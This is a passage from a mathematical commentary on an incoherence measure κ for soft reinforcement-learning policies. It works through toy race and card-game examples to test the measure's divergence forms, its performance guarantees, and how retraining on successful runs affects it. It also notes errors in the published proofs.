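Computing κ requires the action probabilities of the agent's own soft policy, which depend on the agent's chances of success. In a small task, we can calculate those chances exactly by working backwards. In a large task, we have to estimate them, for example by trying each action and letting the agent continue from there. Errors in these estimates carry over into κ, and more rollouts of the agent do not remove them.

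Estimates from log-ratios can also be noisy. A single race by the goal-conditioned runner gives either −0.357 or 0.336, and the standard deviation is 0.34, almost six times κ. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of κ takes about 3,300 races.

We can instead use the rollouts only to find which states the agent visits, and calculate the full divergence between the two policies in each one. In this example, every race then gives exactly 0.059. This method does not always reduce the noise, though. For example, in the comparison with the coin-tosser, the log-ratios per race are 0.470 and 0.182, while the sums of the state divergences are further apart, at 0.713 and 0.020.

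Comparing all the action probabilities also helps when κ is infinite. Consider a runner who always takes the ridge, turns the wrong way there once in a hundred races, and would toss a coin in the forest. Its own soft policy never turns the wrong way, so κ is infinite. But fifty sampled races have a 61% chance of including no wrong turn, in which case the log-ratios give an estimate of 0.55 nats. Comparing the action probabilities on the ridge reveals the infinite divergence in the first race.

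The visited-state form also shows where incoherence arises. For example, only 0.059 of the 0.475 nats for the runner with the harmless forest habit come from the first fork. At that fork, this runner is identical to the runner without the habit, so its higher total doesn't mean that it is much worse at anticipating its own choices.

This breakdown shows which actions don't fit the agent's values, but the cause may be elsewhere. The runner's incoherence arises at the first fork because conditioning on success also changed what the runner does at the second.

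### Swapping the two policies

Reversing the order of the policies changes the log-ratio and also the source of the trajectories, which then come from the own soft policy. The proof still works with the roles exchanged, and at δ = 1 it gives:

| Runner | From the runner to its own soft policy (κ) | From its own soft policy to the runner |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned | 0.0592 | 0.0596 |
| Goal-conditioned, with the forest habit | 0.475 | infinite |
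| Coin-tossing | infinite | 0.297 |

For the goal-conditioned runner the order hardly matters, but in the other two rows it determines which runner gets an infinite score. Karwowski and Douglas's order gives an infinite score to an agent that does something its values rule out. The reverse order would give one to an agent that never does something its values allow, so an agent that always picks its best action would score infinity whenever an alternative had any chance of success. The reverse order is also less practical, since estimating it directly would require rollouts from a policy that nobody has deployed.

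The coin-tosser's 0.297 is a sum of the same divergences as its 0.713 under the 2024 definition, but with the divergence at the ridge weighted by only 0.4, the probability that the soft policy goes there.

One can also keep the log-ratio and change only the weights. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) describes a training method, TRPO, that compares a new policy with the old one but weights the states by the old policy's visits. This leaves out the new policy's effect on which states are visited. Weighting the habitual runner's divergences by its soft policy's visits in the same way would give 0.356 instead of 0.475, and the result would no longer be a divergence between trajectories.

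### The divergence between occupancy measures

Karwowski and Douglas describe the visited-state form as a per-state divergence averaged over the occupancy measure. This is easy to confuse with the divergence between two occupancy measures, which also compares how often the policies visit each state. The chain rule for KL divergence connects the two. At any step,

KL between state-action pairs = KL between states + average KL between actions given the state

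Incoherence adds up only the last term. For the goal-conditioned runner and its own soft policy:

| | Between states | Between actions given the state | Between state-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Step 2 | 0.059 | 0 | 0.059 |
| Sum | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.118 |

The sum for state-action pairs is twice the incoherence because it counts the same departure twice. The runner takes the forest trail too often at step 1, so it is in the forest too often at step 2, even though it follows its soft policy there.

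The sum would count the difference again at every later step until the two trails met again, if they ever did. The state and action at any one step are only part of the trajectory, and discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence, so in a task of T steps the sum is at most T times the incoherence.

### Discounting

Endless tasks usually have a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Step t, counting from 0, gets weight γ^t. Multiplying all the weights by 1 − γ makes them add up to 1. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) calls the visited-state form with these normalized weights the Kakade divergence.

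This version also has a trajectory form. Suppose that after every step the task ends with probability 1 − γ, regardless of what the agent does. Step t then takes place with probability γ^t, which is its weight before multiplying by 1 − γ. The probability of ending is the same under both policies, so it cancels, as the other transition probabilities do. The Kakade divergence is therefore 1 − γ times the divergence between these trajectories of random length.

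Discounting also limits how often an occupancy comparison can count the same departure. Moulin and Neu (2023), in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming*, prove that the divergence between two discounted state-action occupancy measures is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the Kakade divergence. They begin with the chain rule and then bound the part that compares states. A discounted state occupancy is a mixture, with weight 1 − γ on the starting distribution and weight γ on the states that follow the current state-action pairs. The starting distributions are identical, and passing through the same transitions cannot increase a divergence. If D is the divergence between state-action pairs and K the Kakade divergence, then

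D ≤ γD + K, and so D ≤ K/(1 − γ)

The race reaches this limit if runners stay forever at separate finish lines for the ridge and the forest. The occupancy measures then reflect the first turn at every later step, so D is exactly K/(1 − γ), which is ten times K at γ = 0.9. If all runners instead move to the same final state after the second step, D is only 1.9 times K at the same γ.

Karwowski and Douglas set γ to 1 throughout, on the grounds that an extra terminal state can always replace discounting. But the terminal state can affect the chances of success as well as the weights. Suppose a race that ends early counts as a success. At γ = 0.9, the chance of success through the forest rises from 0.75 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775, while the chance over the ridge stays at 1. A runner who still takes the ridge 40% of the time has an incoherence of 0.054 nats instead of 0.059. If an early end counts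 as a failure, both chances shrink by the same factor and the incoherence stays at 0.059.

The paper leaves tasks that never end to future work. The main difficulty there is defining the soft values, because the backward calculation has no last step to start from. The equality of the two forms is less of a problem, since it still holds with discounting.

### A geometric reading

The visited-state form also has an interpretation as a Bregman divergence. Such a divergence starts from a convex function and measures how far the function at one point lies above its tangent at another. Neu and colleagues use the function

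R(μ) = Σ μ(s, a) log π(a|s)

where μ is a state-action occupancy measure and π(a|s) is the share of visits to s in which the agent takes a. This is the negative of the conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the actions are once the state is known. The slope of R with respect to μ(s, a) works out as log π(a|s). The tangent at another occupancy measure μ′, evaluated at μ, is therefore Σ μ(s, a) log π′(a|s), and the gap between R and the tangent is

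Σ μ(s, a) log(π(a|s) / π′(a|s))

This is the visited-state form. If we start from the ordinary negative entropy, Σ μ(s, a) log μ(s, a), we get the divergence between occupancy measures instead. The two quantities differ only in the convex function used to derive them.

Neu and colleagues proved this for long-run averages. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, give a discounted version, which assumes that every state can be a starting state and that the reference policy gives every action a positive probability. The race meets neither condition, but the same algebra works there if we leave out the states and actions that neither policy uses.

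This reading is useful because, for a fixed reference policy, the divergence is a convex function of the occupancy measure. Kubo and colleagues use this to prove that after k updates their training method is within a constant times 1/k of the best value. Müller and Cayci point out that the divergence is not generally convex in the policy's action probabilities, because changing an early choice also changes the weights of later states. Averaging two occupancy measures corresponds to tossing a coin before the race to choose one policy to follow throughout, whereas averaging two policies means tossing a new coin at every fork.

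The convexity is not guaranteed for incoherence, because its reference policy, the own soft policy, changes with π. The guarantees for methods that keep a policy close to a fixed reference therefore do not apply to methods for lowering κ directly.

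## Does a coherent policy perform well?

Karwowski and Douglas acknowledge that a coherent policy can perform much worse than the best one and that the best policy can be incoherent, though they expect greater coherence to improve performance on average. To guarantee performance, a policy with κ = 0 must also be coherent in every state, including those it never visits, and the temperature must be low. Even then, the guarantee covers the chance of success, not the expected reward.

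### What a nat of incoherence is worth

In a given state, let Z be the sum of exp(Q/δ) over the available actions. The agent's own soft policy gives each action the probability exp(Q/δ)/Z. Putting this into the formula for the KL divergence gives

KL(π(·|s) ‖ own soft policy) = log Z − (average Q/δ + entropy)

The average is over the actions that π takes in the state, and the entropy of its choice is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). The sum in brackets is a one-step soft value, which is higher when a policy favours promising actions and when it spreads its choices. Because a KL divergence is never negative, this sum can't exceed log Z, and only the agent's own soft policy reaches that maximum. Incoherence in a state is therefore the one-step soft value that the agent forgoes, judged by its own chances of success. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) derives the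 same identity, with values that also include the entropy of later choices.

For the goal-conditioned runner at the first fork, with δ = 1, Z is 1 + 3/4 and log Z is 0.5596. The comparison with its own soft policy is:

| | Goal-conditioned runner | Its own soft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking the ridge | 0.4 | 0.571 |
| Average Q | −0.1726 | −0.1233 |
| Entropy | 0.6730 | 0.6829 |
| One-step soft value | 0.5004 | 0.5596 |

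The difference is 0.0592 nats, the incoherence found earlier. Most of it (0.0493) comes from choosing the worse trail too often, and the other 0.0099 comes from being slightly too predictable.

The two parts can also have opposite signs. In a single choice between a sure success and a 3/4 chance of success, the player who always takes the sure success has an average Q 0.123 higher than that of its soft policy. But its entropy is 0.683 nats lower, so its incoherence is 0.56 even though the player never fails.

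If the entropy stays the same, each extra nat of incoherence lowers the average logarithm of the success chance by the temperature, δ. This is like multiplying the chance by 0.37 at δ = 1, or by 0.90 at δ = 0.1. Incoherence values at different temperatures are therefore in different units, and multiplying κ by δ puts them on a common scale. For the goal-conditioned runner, κ rises from 0.059 at δ = 1 to 1.11 at δ = 0.1, but δκ rises only from 0.059 to 0.111.

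### Coherent but soft

For the race at δ = 1, the backward construction produces a policy that takes the ridge with probability 4/7 and never falls. It succeeds with probability 4/7 + 3/7 × 3/4 = 25/28, or about 0.893. This is better than the goal-conditioned runner's 0.85, but the best policy always succeeds. The constructed policy sometimes fails because the softmax gives some weight to the worse trail. Its success probability is 0.987 at δ = 0.1 and falls towards 0.875 as the temperature δ becomes very high.

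Coherence improves performance more when success takes a longer plan. The conditioned player wins the three-card game with probability 2/3 and the ten-card version with probability 0.502. A player built backwards at δ = 1 opens with a diamond two thirds of the time and then plays correctly, so it wins with probability 5/6 however many cards there are.

The losses from a soft response can also compound over a long task. Suppose a runner meets ten forks in a row. At each one, the first path is safe and the second ends the race in failure a quarter of the time, and both lead on to the same next fork. The later forks reduce the chance of finishing by the same factor on both paths, so a coherent runner at δ = 1 takes the safe path with probability 4/7 every time. It completes the race with probability (25/28)^10, or about 0.32, compared with 0.26 for a runner who tosses a coin at every fork. The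 coherent runner therefore does only slightly better than chance, even though it has κ = 0 and makes no mistake about its later choices.

### A blunder the agent never reaches

Consider a runner that would always turn the wrong way on the ridge and therefore always takes the forest trail, where it chooses between the two paths with equal probability. Its own chance of success is 0 over the ridge and 3/4 through the forest. Its soft policy also never takes the ridge and chooses between the forest paths with equal probability, so the incoherence is zero at every temperature. But the runner succeeds only three quarters of the time, less often than the goal-conditioned runner.

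This runner is right to avoid the ridge because it would take a wrong turn there. The wrong turn is the flaw in its policy, but κ gives it no weight because the runner never takes the ridge. A second runner also always takes the forest but would turn correctly on the ridge. Both runners behave the same way in every race, yet the second has an incoherence of 0.85 nats at δ = 1 because it avoids a trail on which it would have succeeded. An evaluator who only watches races therefore can't tell whether the agent is coherent, and has to put it on the ridge to see which way it turns.

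The example still works if the chance of success is slightly above zero. Suppose a fall counts as a success one time in a thousand. A runner that always falls on the ridge, and takes the ridge as rarely as its soft policy does, goes that way about once in 750 races. Its incoherence at δ = 1 is only 0.009 nats, and it succeeds with probability 0.749.

### Requiring coherence in every state

On the ridge, the soft policy always takes the upper path and the blundering runner never does, so the divergence there is infinite. Requiring the two policies to agree in every state, visited or not, rules this runner out. For any order-respecting rule, the only policy that then qualifies is the one the backward construction produces, leaving aside states where success is impossible. Under the weaker condition κ = 0, the race has two solutions at each temperature, including the blundering runner.

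This distinction affects one of the results in the 2026 paper. Karwowski and Douglas state that a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment is coherent if and only if it is greedy, meaning that it always takes an action with the highest soft Q-value under the policy itself. They assume a rule that always picks the best action when there is a unique one. Their proof assumes coherence and then picks an arbitrary state, but κ = 0 does not constrain what the policy does in states it never visits. If the blundering runner always takes one particular forest path, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of that path, κ is zero although the runner isn't greedy on the ridge. The result requires either coherence in every state or a definition of "greedy" that covers only visited states.

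The converse, that a greedy policy is coherent, has a problem with ties. Its proof uses a rule chosen afterwards to break each tie the way the policy does. Such a rule isn't order-respecting, because it doesn't give tied actions equal weight. Even without that requirement, the rule depends only on the values, so it can't match a policy that breaks identical ties differently in different states. The equivalence holds when no state has a tie for the best action.

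A greedy policy that is coherent in every state has the best possible chance of success. At the last step, it takes the action most likely to succeed. One step earlier, its values are already based on the best last action, so the greedy action is also the best one there. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

A similar argument gives a guarantee for the softmax. Let A be the number of actions in each state. At the last step, a coherent policy's average Q plus δ times its entropy equals δ log Z, which is at least the highest Q. The entropy is at most log A, so the average Q and the log of the success chance are both within δ log A of the highest Q. Each earlier step adds at most another δ log A to this gap. A policy that is coherent in every state of a T-step task therefore succeeds with at least A^(−δT) times the best possible probability, even when transitions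 are random.

For the ten forks, this bound is useless at δ = 1, where it guarantees a success probability of only 0.001. At δ = 0.1 it guarantees 0.5, and the coherent runner succeeds with probability 0.87. The bound also shows how low the temperature has to be, since keeping the same guarantee on a task twice as long requires halving δ.

### Why κ does not bound the loss

The blundering runner's chance of success from each point on the best policy's route shows where it falls short. That chance is 0.75 at the start, 0 on the ridge and 1 after the correct turn. The two changes, −0.75 and +1, sum to the gap of 0.25 between this runner and the best policy. All of the gain comes on the ridge, which matters because the best policy goes there. For the goal-conditioned runner, the chances are 0.85, 1 and 1, so its whole gap of 0.15 arises at the first fork.

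*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* uses this kind of accounting to prove a bound. It measures performance by total reward plus entropy, and its values include the entropy of later choices. The proof follows the best policy's trajectories and adds up how much that policy gains over the agent at each state, judged by the agent's values. No policy can have a one-step soft value above δ log Z, and the agent's is below this maximum by exactly δ times the agent's divergence from its own soft policy. The total loss is therefore at most δ times the sum of these divergences, weighted by how often the best policy visits each state.

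If one compares the agent with the optimal soft policy instead, weighting the divergences by the agent's own visits turns the bound into an equality. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for discounted tasks at temperature 1. The logarithm of the optimal policy's action probability equals the optimal Q-value minus the optimal value of the state. Substituting this into the sum of rewards and entropies cancels the values at successive steps and leaves only the divergences. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) uses both the equality and the bound to show that, under its assumptions, the loss shrinks exponentially during training.

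| Policy the agent is compared with | States weighted by the visits of | δ × the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal soft policy | the agent | equals the loss |
| Agent's own soft policy | the optimal soft policy | is at least the loss |
| Agent's own soft policy | the agent | gives no bound |

The last row is the combination that κ uses, although κ leaves later entropy out of its values. This combination is practical because estimating κ takes only rollouts of the agent, whereas finding the optimal soft policy and its visits requires solving the task first. The drawback is that a low κ doesn't guarantee good performance.

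Including later entropy in the values also changes how coherence relates to optimality. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that with such values, a policy is fully consistent exactly when it is optimal for reward plus entropy, provided the consistency holds for every action and not just on average over the actions the policy takes. In Karwowski and Douglas's version, each choice trades success against its own entropy, but the values exclude the entropy of later choices. A coherent policy therefore doesn't maximise a single total across its choices.

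### Optimal policies that are incoherent

The best runner in the race, who always takes the ridge and turns correctly, has an incoherence of 0.56 nats at δ = 1, more than nine times the goal-conditioned runner's. The coherent policy takes the ridge four times in seven and succeeds with probability 0.893. Changing it to always take the ridge raises the chance of success to 1 and raises κ from 0 to 0.56. Douglas and colleagues had made a similar point about their earlier definition, under which training that improves an agent's play need not make it more coherent, except in the limit.

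Lowering the temperature removes the best runner's incoherence, but it doesn't help when actions tie. Suppose every run through the forest succeeds. A coin-tossing runner then succeeds half the time over the ridge and always through the forest. Conditioning on success therefore gives the ridge a probability of 1/3 and the forest 2/3. The conditioned runner always turns correctly on the ridge, so it succeeds in every race and is optimal.

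Its own chances of success are now 1 on both trails, and every order-respecting rule splits the choice evenly. The incoherence is

κ = (1/3) ln(2/3) + (2/3) ln(4/3) ≈ 0.057 nats

at every temperature. In the original race, where the runner's preference for the forest costs it 15% of its races, κ at δ = 1 is 0.059. The two numbers are almost the same, and nothing in them reveals that only one of the runners ever fails.

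Their breakdowns differ, however. The average Q is zero for both trails when every forest run succeeds, so the whole 0.057 nats is forgone entropy. Changing the temperature to δ = 0.1 also separates the cases, leaving the tied runner's incoherence at 0.057 but raising the original runner's to 1.11.

A very low temperature, however, magnifies differences that hardly matter. If the forest succeeds 999 times in a thousand, the conditioned runner loses fewer than one race in a thousand, yet its incoherence at δ = 0.0001 is 6.0 nats. On the common scale, δκ is only 0.0006, which reflects the small stakes much better.

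### Lowering the temperature to zero

Karwowski and Douglas prove that if the Q-values stay fixed and δ falls to zero, the softmax policy converges to an even split among the highest-valued actions. They add that this limiting policy is optimal if the values come from an optimal policy, but may not be if they come from a worse one.

The coin-tossing runner shows how a worse policy's values can be misleading. Its value for the forest is 3/4, against 1/2 for the alternative. A softmax over these values does worse as it responds to them more sharply. It succeeds with probability 0.85 at δ = 1, 0.83 at δ = 0.5 and 0.75 in the limit as δ approaches 0, where the runner always takes the forest.

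For a policy judged by its own values, the paper offers a test: a policy can be optimal only if its incoherence stays finite as δ falls to zero. The forgone-value identity shows what the test detects. As δ shrinks, δ log Z approaches the highest Q in the state and the entropy term vanishes, so

δκ → Σ_t Σ_s d_t(s) × (highest Q − average Q)

If the policy ever takes an action whose value is below the highest available in that state, the sum is positive and κ grows without limit, roughly as 1/δ. If it takes only the highest-valued actions, κ stays finite and measures how unevenly the policy chooses among tied actions.

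| Runner | Success probability | κ at δ = 1 | κ as δ → 0 | δκ as δ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ridge, turns correctly | 1 | 0.560 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherent at δ = 1 | 0.893 | 0 | infinite | 0.123 |
| Goal-conditioned | 0.85 | 0.059 | infinite | 0.173 |
| Always forest, would turn correctly on the ridge | 0.75 | 0.847 | infinite | 0.288 |
| Always forest, would turn wrongly on the ridge | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
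| Coin-tossing | 0.625 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

(Every runner tosses a coin in the forest.)

The published proof reverses this condition, making the limit finite if and only if the policy gives some probability to every highest-valued action. The direction matters when actions tie for the highest value. If every forest run succeeds, a runner who always takes the ridge is optimal but gives no probability to the forest, which is just as good. Under the published condition, the runner's incoherence would be infinite, but it is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, at every temperature.

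The test is still valid after the correction when transitions are deterministic. Suppose an optimal policy sometimes took a lower-valued action in a state it visits. Moving that action's probability to the highest-valued action would raise the policy's chance of success, so the policy could not have been optimal.

A policy can pass the test without being optimal, as Karwowski and Douglas point out. They suggest a two-step task in which the policy gives zero probability to one of the first actions. In the race, giving the ridge zero probability isn't enough for a suboptimal policy to pass. The runner who always takes the forest but would turn correctly on the ridge rightly fails the test. Only the runner who would take the wrong turn on the ridge passes while being suboptimal, because that wrong turn makes the ridge look worthless.

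The test is also all-or-nothing. A runner who takes the forest once in a thousand races, and otherwise follows the best policy, succeeds with probability 0.99975 but has an infinite limit. The last column of the table is more informative. Its value for this runner would be 0.0003, and it misplaces only one of the six runners listed, the one who blunders only in a state that runner never visits.

### When success and expected reward disagree

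In a deterministic environment, the best policy is the same whether "best" means the highest success probability or the highest expected reward J, because both are highest when every trajectory earns the largest possible total. When transitions are random, the best policy can depend on which definition is used.

Suppose an agent chooses once between a sure reward of −1 and a gamble that gives 0 or −3 with equal probability. The gamble's expected reward is −1.5, so an agent that maximises J takes the sure reward. If we treat exp(reward) as the probability of success, the sure reward succeeds with probability exp(−1), or 0.368, and the gamble with probability (1 + exp(−3))/2, or 0.525. The soft Q-values are the logs of these probabilities, −1 and −0.645, so the gamble has the higher soft Q-value.

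An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 0.446 and has an expected reward of −1.25. Conditioning it on success raises its probability of gambling from 0.5 to 0.588, which raises its success probability to 0.460 but lowers its expected reward to −1.294.

| Policy | Success probability | Expected reward | κ at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the sure reward | 0.368 | −1 | 0.887 |
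| Chooses at random | 0.446 | −1.25 | 0.016 |
| Conditioned on success | 0.460 | −1.294 | 0 |
| Always gambles | 0.525 | −1.5 | 0.531 |

The two criteria rank the four policies in opposite orders. The coherent policy at δ = 1 is the conditioned one, and its expected reward is lower than that of choosing at random.

The reversal happens because the exponential flattens out for bad outcomes. A reward of −3 corresponds to a success chance of 0.05, so lowering the reward further can reduce that chance by at most 0.05. Making the bad outcome worse therefore barely lowers the gamble's overall success probability, while its expected reward keeps falling. The gamble is the right choice if the rewards really are logarithms of success chances, but usually not if they are money or points.

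Changing δ can't fix this, because the temperature acts only after the soft Q-value has averaged over the gamble's outcomes. Every order-respecting rule gives the gamble at least as much weight as the sure reward. Rescaling the rewards beforehand can change the ranking. Multiplying them by 0.4 gives a sure −0.4 against a gamble on 0 or −1.2, and the gamble's soft Q-value is then −0.43, slightly worse than the sure reward. Expected reward ranks the options the same way at any scale, so under random transitions, whether a policy counts as coherent can depend on the units of the rewards.

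The zero-temperature results also need this restriction. The agent that always takes the sure reward maximises expected reward, which is how Karwowski and Douglas define the return. But its soft Q-values are higher for the gamble, so its incoherence rises from 0.89 nats at δ = 1 to 3.58 nats at δ = 0.1, and grows without bound as δ approaches 0. The softmax over its values converges to always gambling, which has the lowest expected reward of any policy in this task.

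## Does retraining a policy on its own actions remove incoherence?

Retraining corrects the mistake about later choices, and each round makes the policy more likely to succeed, but it doesn't bring κ to zero at a fixed temperature. The policy passes close to the coherent one and then moves away, because retraining keeps sharpening the agent's choices while the softmax keeps the coherent policy's choices soft.

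### One round of retraining

Karwowski and Douglas describe retraining as an operator G, which takes a policy and returns that policy conditioned on success. By Bayes' rule,

G(π)(a|s) = π(a|s) × exp Q(s, a) / exp V(s)

where Q and V are π's own soft values. Each round multiplies an action's current probability by its chance of success and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Applying G to the prior gives the goal-conditioned policy, and applying it again conditions that policy in turn.

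To build the retraining data, Douglas and colleagues (2024) run the current policy and keep only the successful runs. Karwowski and Douglas (2026) keep all the runs and condition the model on success after retraining it. Both methods give the same action probabilities, because once the state is known, success at earlier steps gives no further information about the next action. With either method, the transitions must come from the real environment when the agent acts, because transitions in successful runs are luckier than average.

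The backward construction computes each new policy from the values alone, so it stops after at most T rounds. G has no δ and includes the current policy as a factor, so it continues to shift weight as long as one action in use succeeds more often than another.

The two procedures can differ greatly in speed. In the ten-card game, the goal-conditioned player's odds of opening with a diamond start at 1 to 256. From then on, a diamond opening always wins and a heart opening wins half the time, so each round doubles those odds. The two openings become equally likely in round 9. The backward construction at δ = 1 reaches its final odds of 2 to 1 in round 2.

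### Why the chance of success never falls

Take one state and let X be the chance of success after an action, so X = exp Q(s, a). Suppose first that only the choice in this state changes and all later choices still follow the old policy. The new policy weights each action by its old probability times X, so its chance of success is

E[X²] / E[X], averaging over the old policy's actions

E[X²] is at least E[X]² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the new chance, E[X²]/E[X], is at least the old chance, E[X]. The gain is the variance of X divided by its mean.

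Backward induction extends this to policies that change everywhere. At the last step there are no later choices, so the inequality is enough. At any earlier step, if the new policy does at least as well as the old one from every later state, then following it after the current action cannot lower the chance of success, whichever action is taken. By the inequality, reweighting the current actions cannot lower the average chance of success either. The argument also holds when transitions are random.

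In the race, the goal-conditioned runner's X at the first fork is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.75 with probability 0.6. X has a variance of 0.015 and a mean of 0.85. Dividing the variance by the mean gives a gain of 0.018, so the second round raises the success probability from 0.850 to 0.868.

Karwowski and Douglas state the result for the expected reward J, but their proof is for the probability of success. The result for J fails when transitions are random, as in the earlier gamble, where conditioning on success lowered J. It holds in deterministic environments, as explained below.

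Reward-weighted regression, an older training method, has almost the same update. It fits a new policy to the recorded actions, weighting each action by the return that followed it. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that the exact solution multiplies each action's probability by its ordinary expected return and rescales. If the only reward is a yes-or-no success at the end, the expected return is the chance of success and the update is G. Their proof of improvement also relies on the fact that a variance can't be negative. They also note that transforming the rewards first, often with an exponential, can change which policy is best. Such a transformation also causes the gap between success probability and J.

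### Where the process ends

Douglas and colleagues proved that if the prior gives every action a positive probability in every state, repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy. At the last step, the chances of success don't depend on the policy. After k rounds, the odds between two actions a and b are therefore

π_k(a) / π_k(b) = π_0(a) / π_0(b) × (X_a / X_b)^k

If action a succeeds more often than action b, the odds of choosing a over b grow without limit. Once the policy at the last step has nearly settled, the chances of success one step earlier are nearly fixed, so the same argument applies to that step and then to each step before it.

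The condition on the prior is necessary because an action with probability zero stays at zero however much it is multiplied. In theory any positive probability is enough, but retraining may take many rounds. If the recorded runners had taken the ridge once in a million races and tossed a coin at the second fork, a retrained runner would not prefer the ridge until round 51. If a model were trained on a few hundred of their races, its data would probably include no race in which a runner took the ridge.

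The theorem in the 2024 paper measures the distance to the limit by the KL divergence from the limiting policy to the retrained policy, while that paper's appendix and the 2026 paper use the reverse divergence. Only the theorem's version is correct in general. In the race, the limiting policy always takes the ridge, and the divergence from it to the retrained policy falls from 0.92 nats in round 1 to 0.39 in round 5 and continues towards zero. The reverse divergence is infinite in every round because the retrained policy sometimes takes the forest, which the limiting policy never does.

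The 2024 proof also describes the limit as the prior restricted to the best actions in each state and rescaled. This is right for a single step but can fail in longer tasks. In a deterministic environment, the limit is the prior over whole trajectories, restricted to the best ones and rescaled. If every forest run succeeds, both first turns can lead to certain success and the prior splits evenly between them, so under the proof's description the retrained runner would take the ridge half the time. It takes the ridge only a third of the time, because one of the three equally likely best trajectories goes that way.

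### How incoherence falls and then rises

From round 1 onwards, the runner in the original race succeeds with probability 1 if it takes the ridge and 3/4 if it takes the forest, so each further round multiplies the odds of taking the ridge by 4/3.

| Round | Probability of taking the ridge | Success probability | κ at δ = 1, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin tosses) | 0.500 | 0.625 | infinite |
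| 1 | 0.400 | 0.850 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.471 | 0.868 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.542 | 0.886 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.612 | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.678 | 0.920 | 0.024 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | ln(7/4) ≈ 0.560 |

From round 1 on, the soft policy implied by the runner's own values at δ = 1 takes the ridge with probability 4/7, or 0.571. The retrained runner takes it less often than that through round 3 and more often from round 4 on. Someone monitoring training with κ at δ = 1 would therefore see the score get worse after round 3 while the runner kept improving. Karwowski and Douglas saw the same fall and rise in simulations, which they explain by noting that retraining raises the return, whereas the softmax policy also favors entropy.

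A lower temperature delays the turning point. In this race, κ is lowest near round 1/δ + 2.4, which is about round 3 when δ = 1 and round 12 when δ = 0.1.

The extra 2.4 rounds come from the original mistake. If the recorded runners had always turned correctly on the ridge, the odds of taking it after k rounds would be (4/3)^k. They are half that, because the estimate for the ridge in round 1 came from runners who tossed a coin and fell half the time. Every later round uses the right chances of success, but the factor of one half remains until the odds grow large enough that it no longer matters.

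Under the 2024 definition, which measures how much another round of retraining would change the policy, incoherence vanishes in the limit. Douglas and colleagues state this as a corollary. But it doesn't fall steadily. In the race, it rises from 0.0102 in round 1 to 0.0103 in round 2, then falls to 0.0100 in round 3 and 0.0093 in round 4.

### Lowering the temperature as the rounds go on

For the new definition, Karwowski and Douglas claim that κ approaches zero as δ falls to zero and the number of rounds grows. They note that holding either one fixed isn't enough. However, the claim is too strong when written as a limit in two variables, because it then covers every way of changing them together.

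A single choice between a reward of 0 and a reward of −1 shows the problem. Starting from an even split, the agent prefers the better action at odds of e^k to 1 after k rounds. Its own soft policy prefers it at odds of e^(1/δ) to 1. What happens to κ depends on how quickly δ falls:

| Temperature | κ as the number of rounds k grows |
|---|---|
| δ = 1 | approaches 0.31 |
| δ = 1/k | 0 in every round |
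| δ = e^(−k) | approaches 1 |
| δ = e^(−2k) | grows without limit |

In the last two rows, the soft policy drives the probability of the worse action toward zero faster than retraining does. By round 5 the agent takes that action less than 1% of the time, but at δ = 0.001 this is still enough for a κ of 6.7 nats. The temperature therefore has to depend on the number of rounds, and δ = 1/k is a natural choice.

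The claim also holds only if no actions tie for best along the optimal route. In the version of the race where every forest run succeeds, the goal-conditioned runner already succeeds every time, so retraining changes nothing and κ stays at 0.057 nats at every temperature.

The result holds with both restrictions. At δ = 1/k, the retrained runner's κ in the original race falls from 0.059 nats in round 1 to 0.048 in round 5, 0.018 in round 10 and 0.001 in round 20. So retraining makes the runner coherent only when it is judged by a standard that gets stricter each round.

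### Retraining as a lower temperature

The choice δ = 1/k works because retraining itself lowers a temperature. Karwowski and Douglas's main theorem is that, in deterministic environments, retraining produces the same policies as conditioning the original prior once on rewards multiplied by a factor α. This factor is an inverse temperature, so a larger α means a lower temperature.

The equality is easiest to see for whole trajectories. In a deterministic environment, one round of G multiplies each trajectory's probability by exp(R), where R is its total reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After k rounds the factor is exp(kR). Multiplying all the rewards by k and conditioning once gives the same factor, so k rounds correspond to α = k. The prior remains a separate factor, so the result holds for any prior.

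In the race, after five rounds, the successful ridge trajectory has a weight of 1/4 and the two forest trajectories have a combined weight of 1/2 × (3/4)^5, or 0.119. The ridge's share of the total weight is therefore 0.678, as in the table.

This also explains why J rises in deterministic environments. With trajectories weighted by exp(αR), the average of R increases with α at a rate equal to the variance of R. The gain in J from round k is therefore the average variance of R as α goes from k − 1 to k.

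Karwowski and Douglas use the correspondence to derive a rate of improvement, but their formula needs a correction. They give the gain in round k as 1/k times an expression involving derivatives of return and entropy, plus an error of order 1/k². In their proof, the factor is instead 1/(k(k − 1)), the difference between the temperatures 1/(k − 1) and 1/k. With this factor, the main term is no larger in order than the error term, so the printed formula doesn't determine the gain.

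In a finite task, the improvement is eventually much faster than either factor suggests. The race runner's probability of failure is multiplied each round by a factor that approaches 3/4. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues proved this kind of geometric convergence for reward-weighted regression in finite tasks with positive rewards. Putting the race's success chances into their bound gives a factor of 0.87.

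### Folding the policy into the reward

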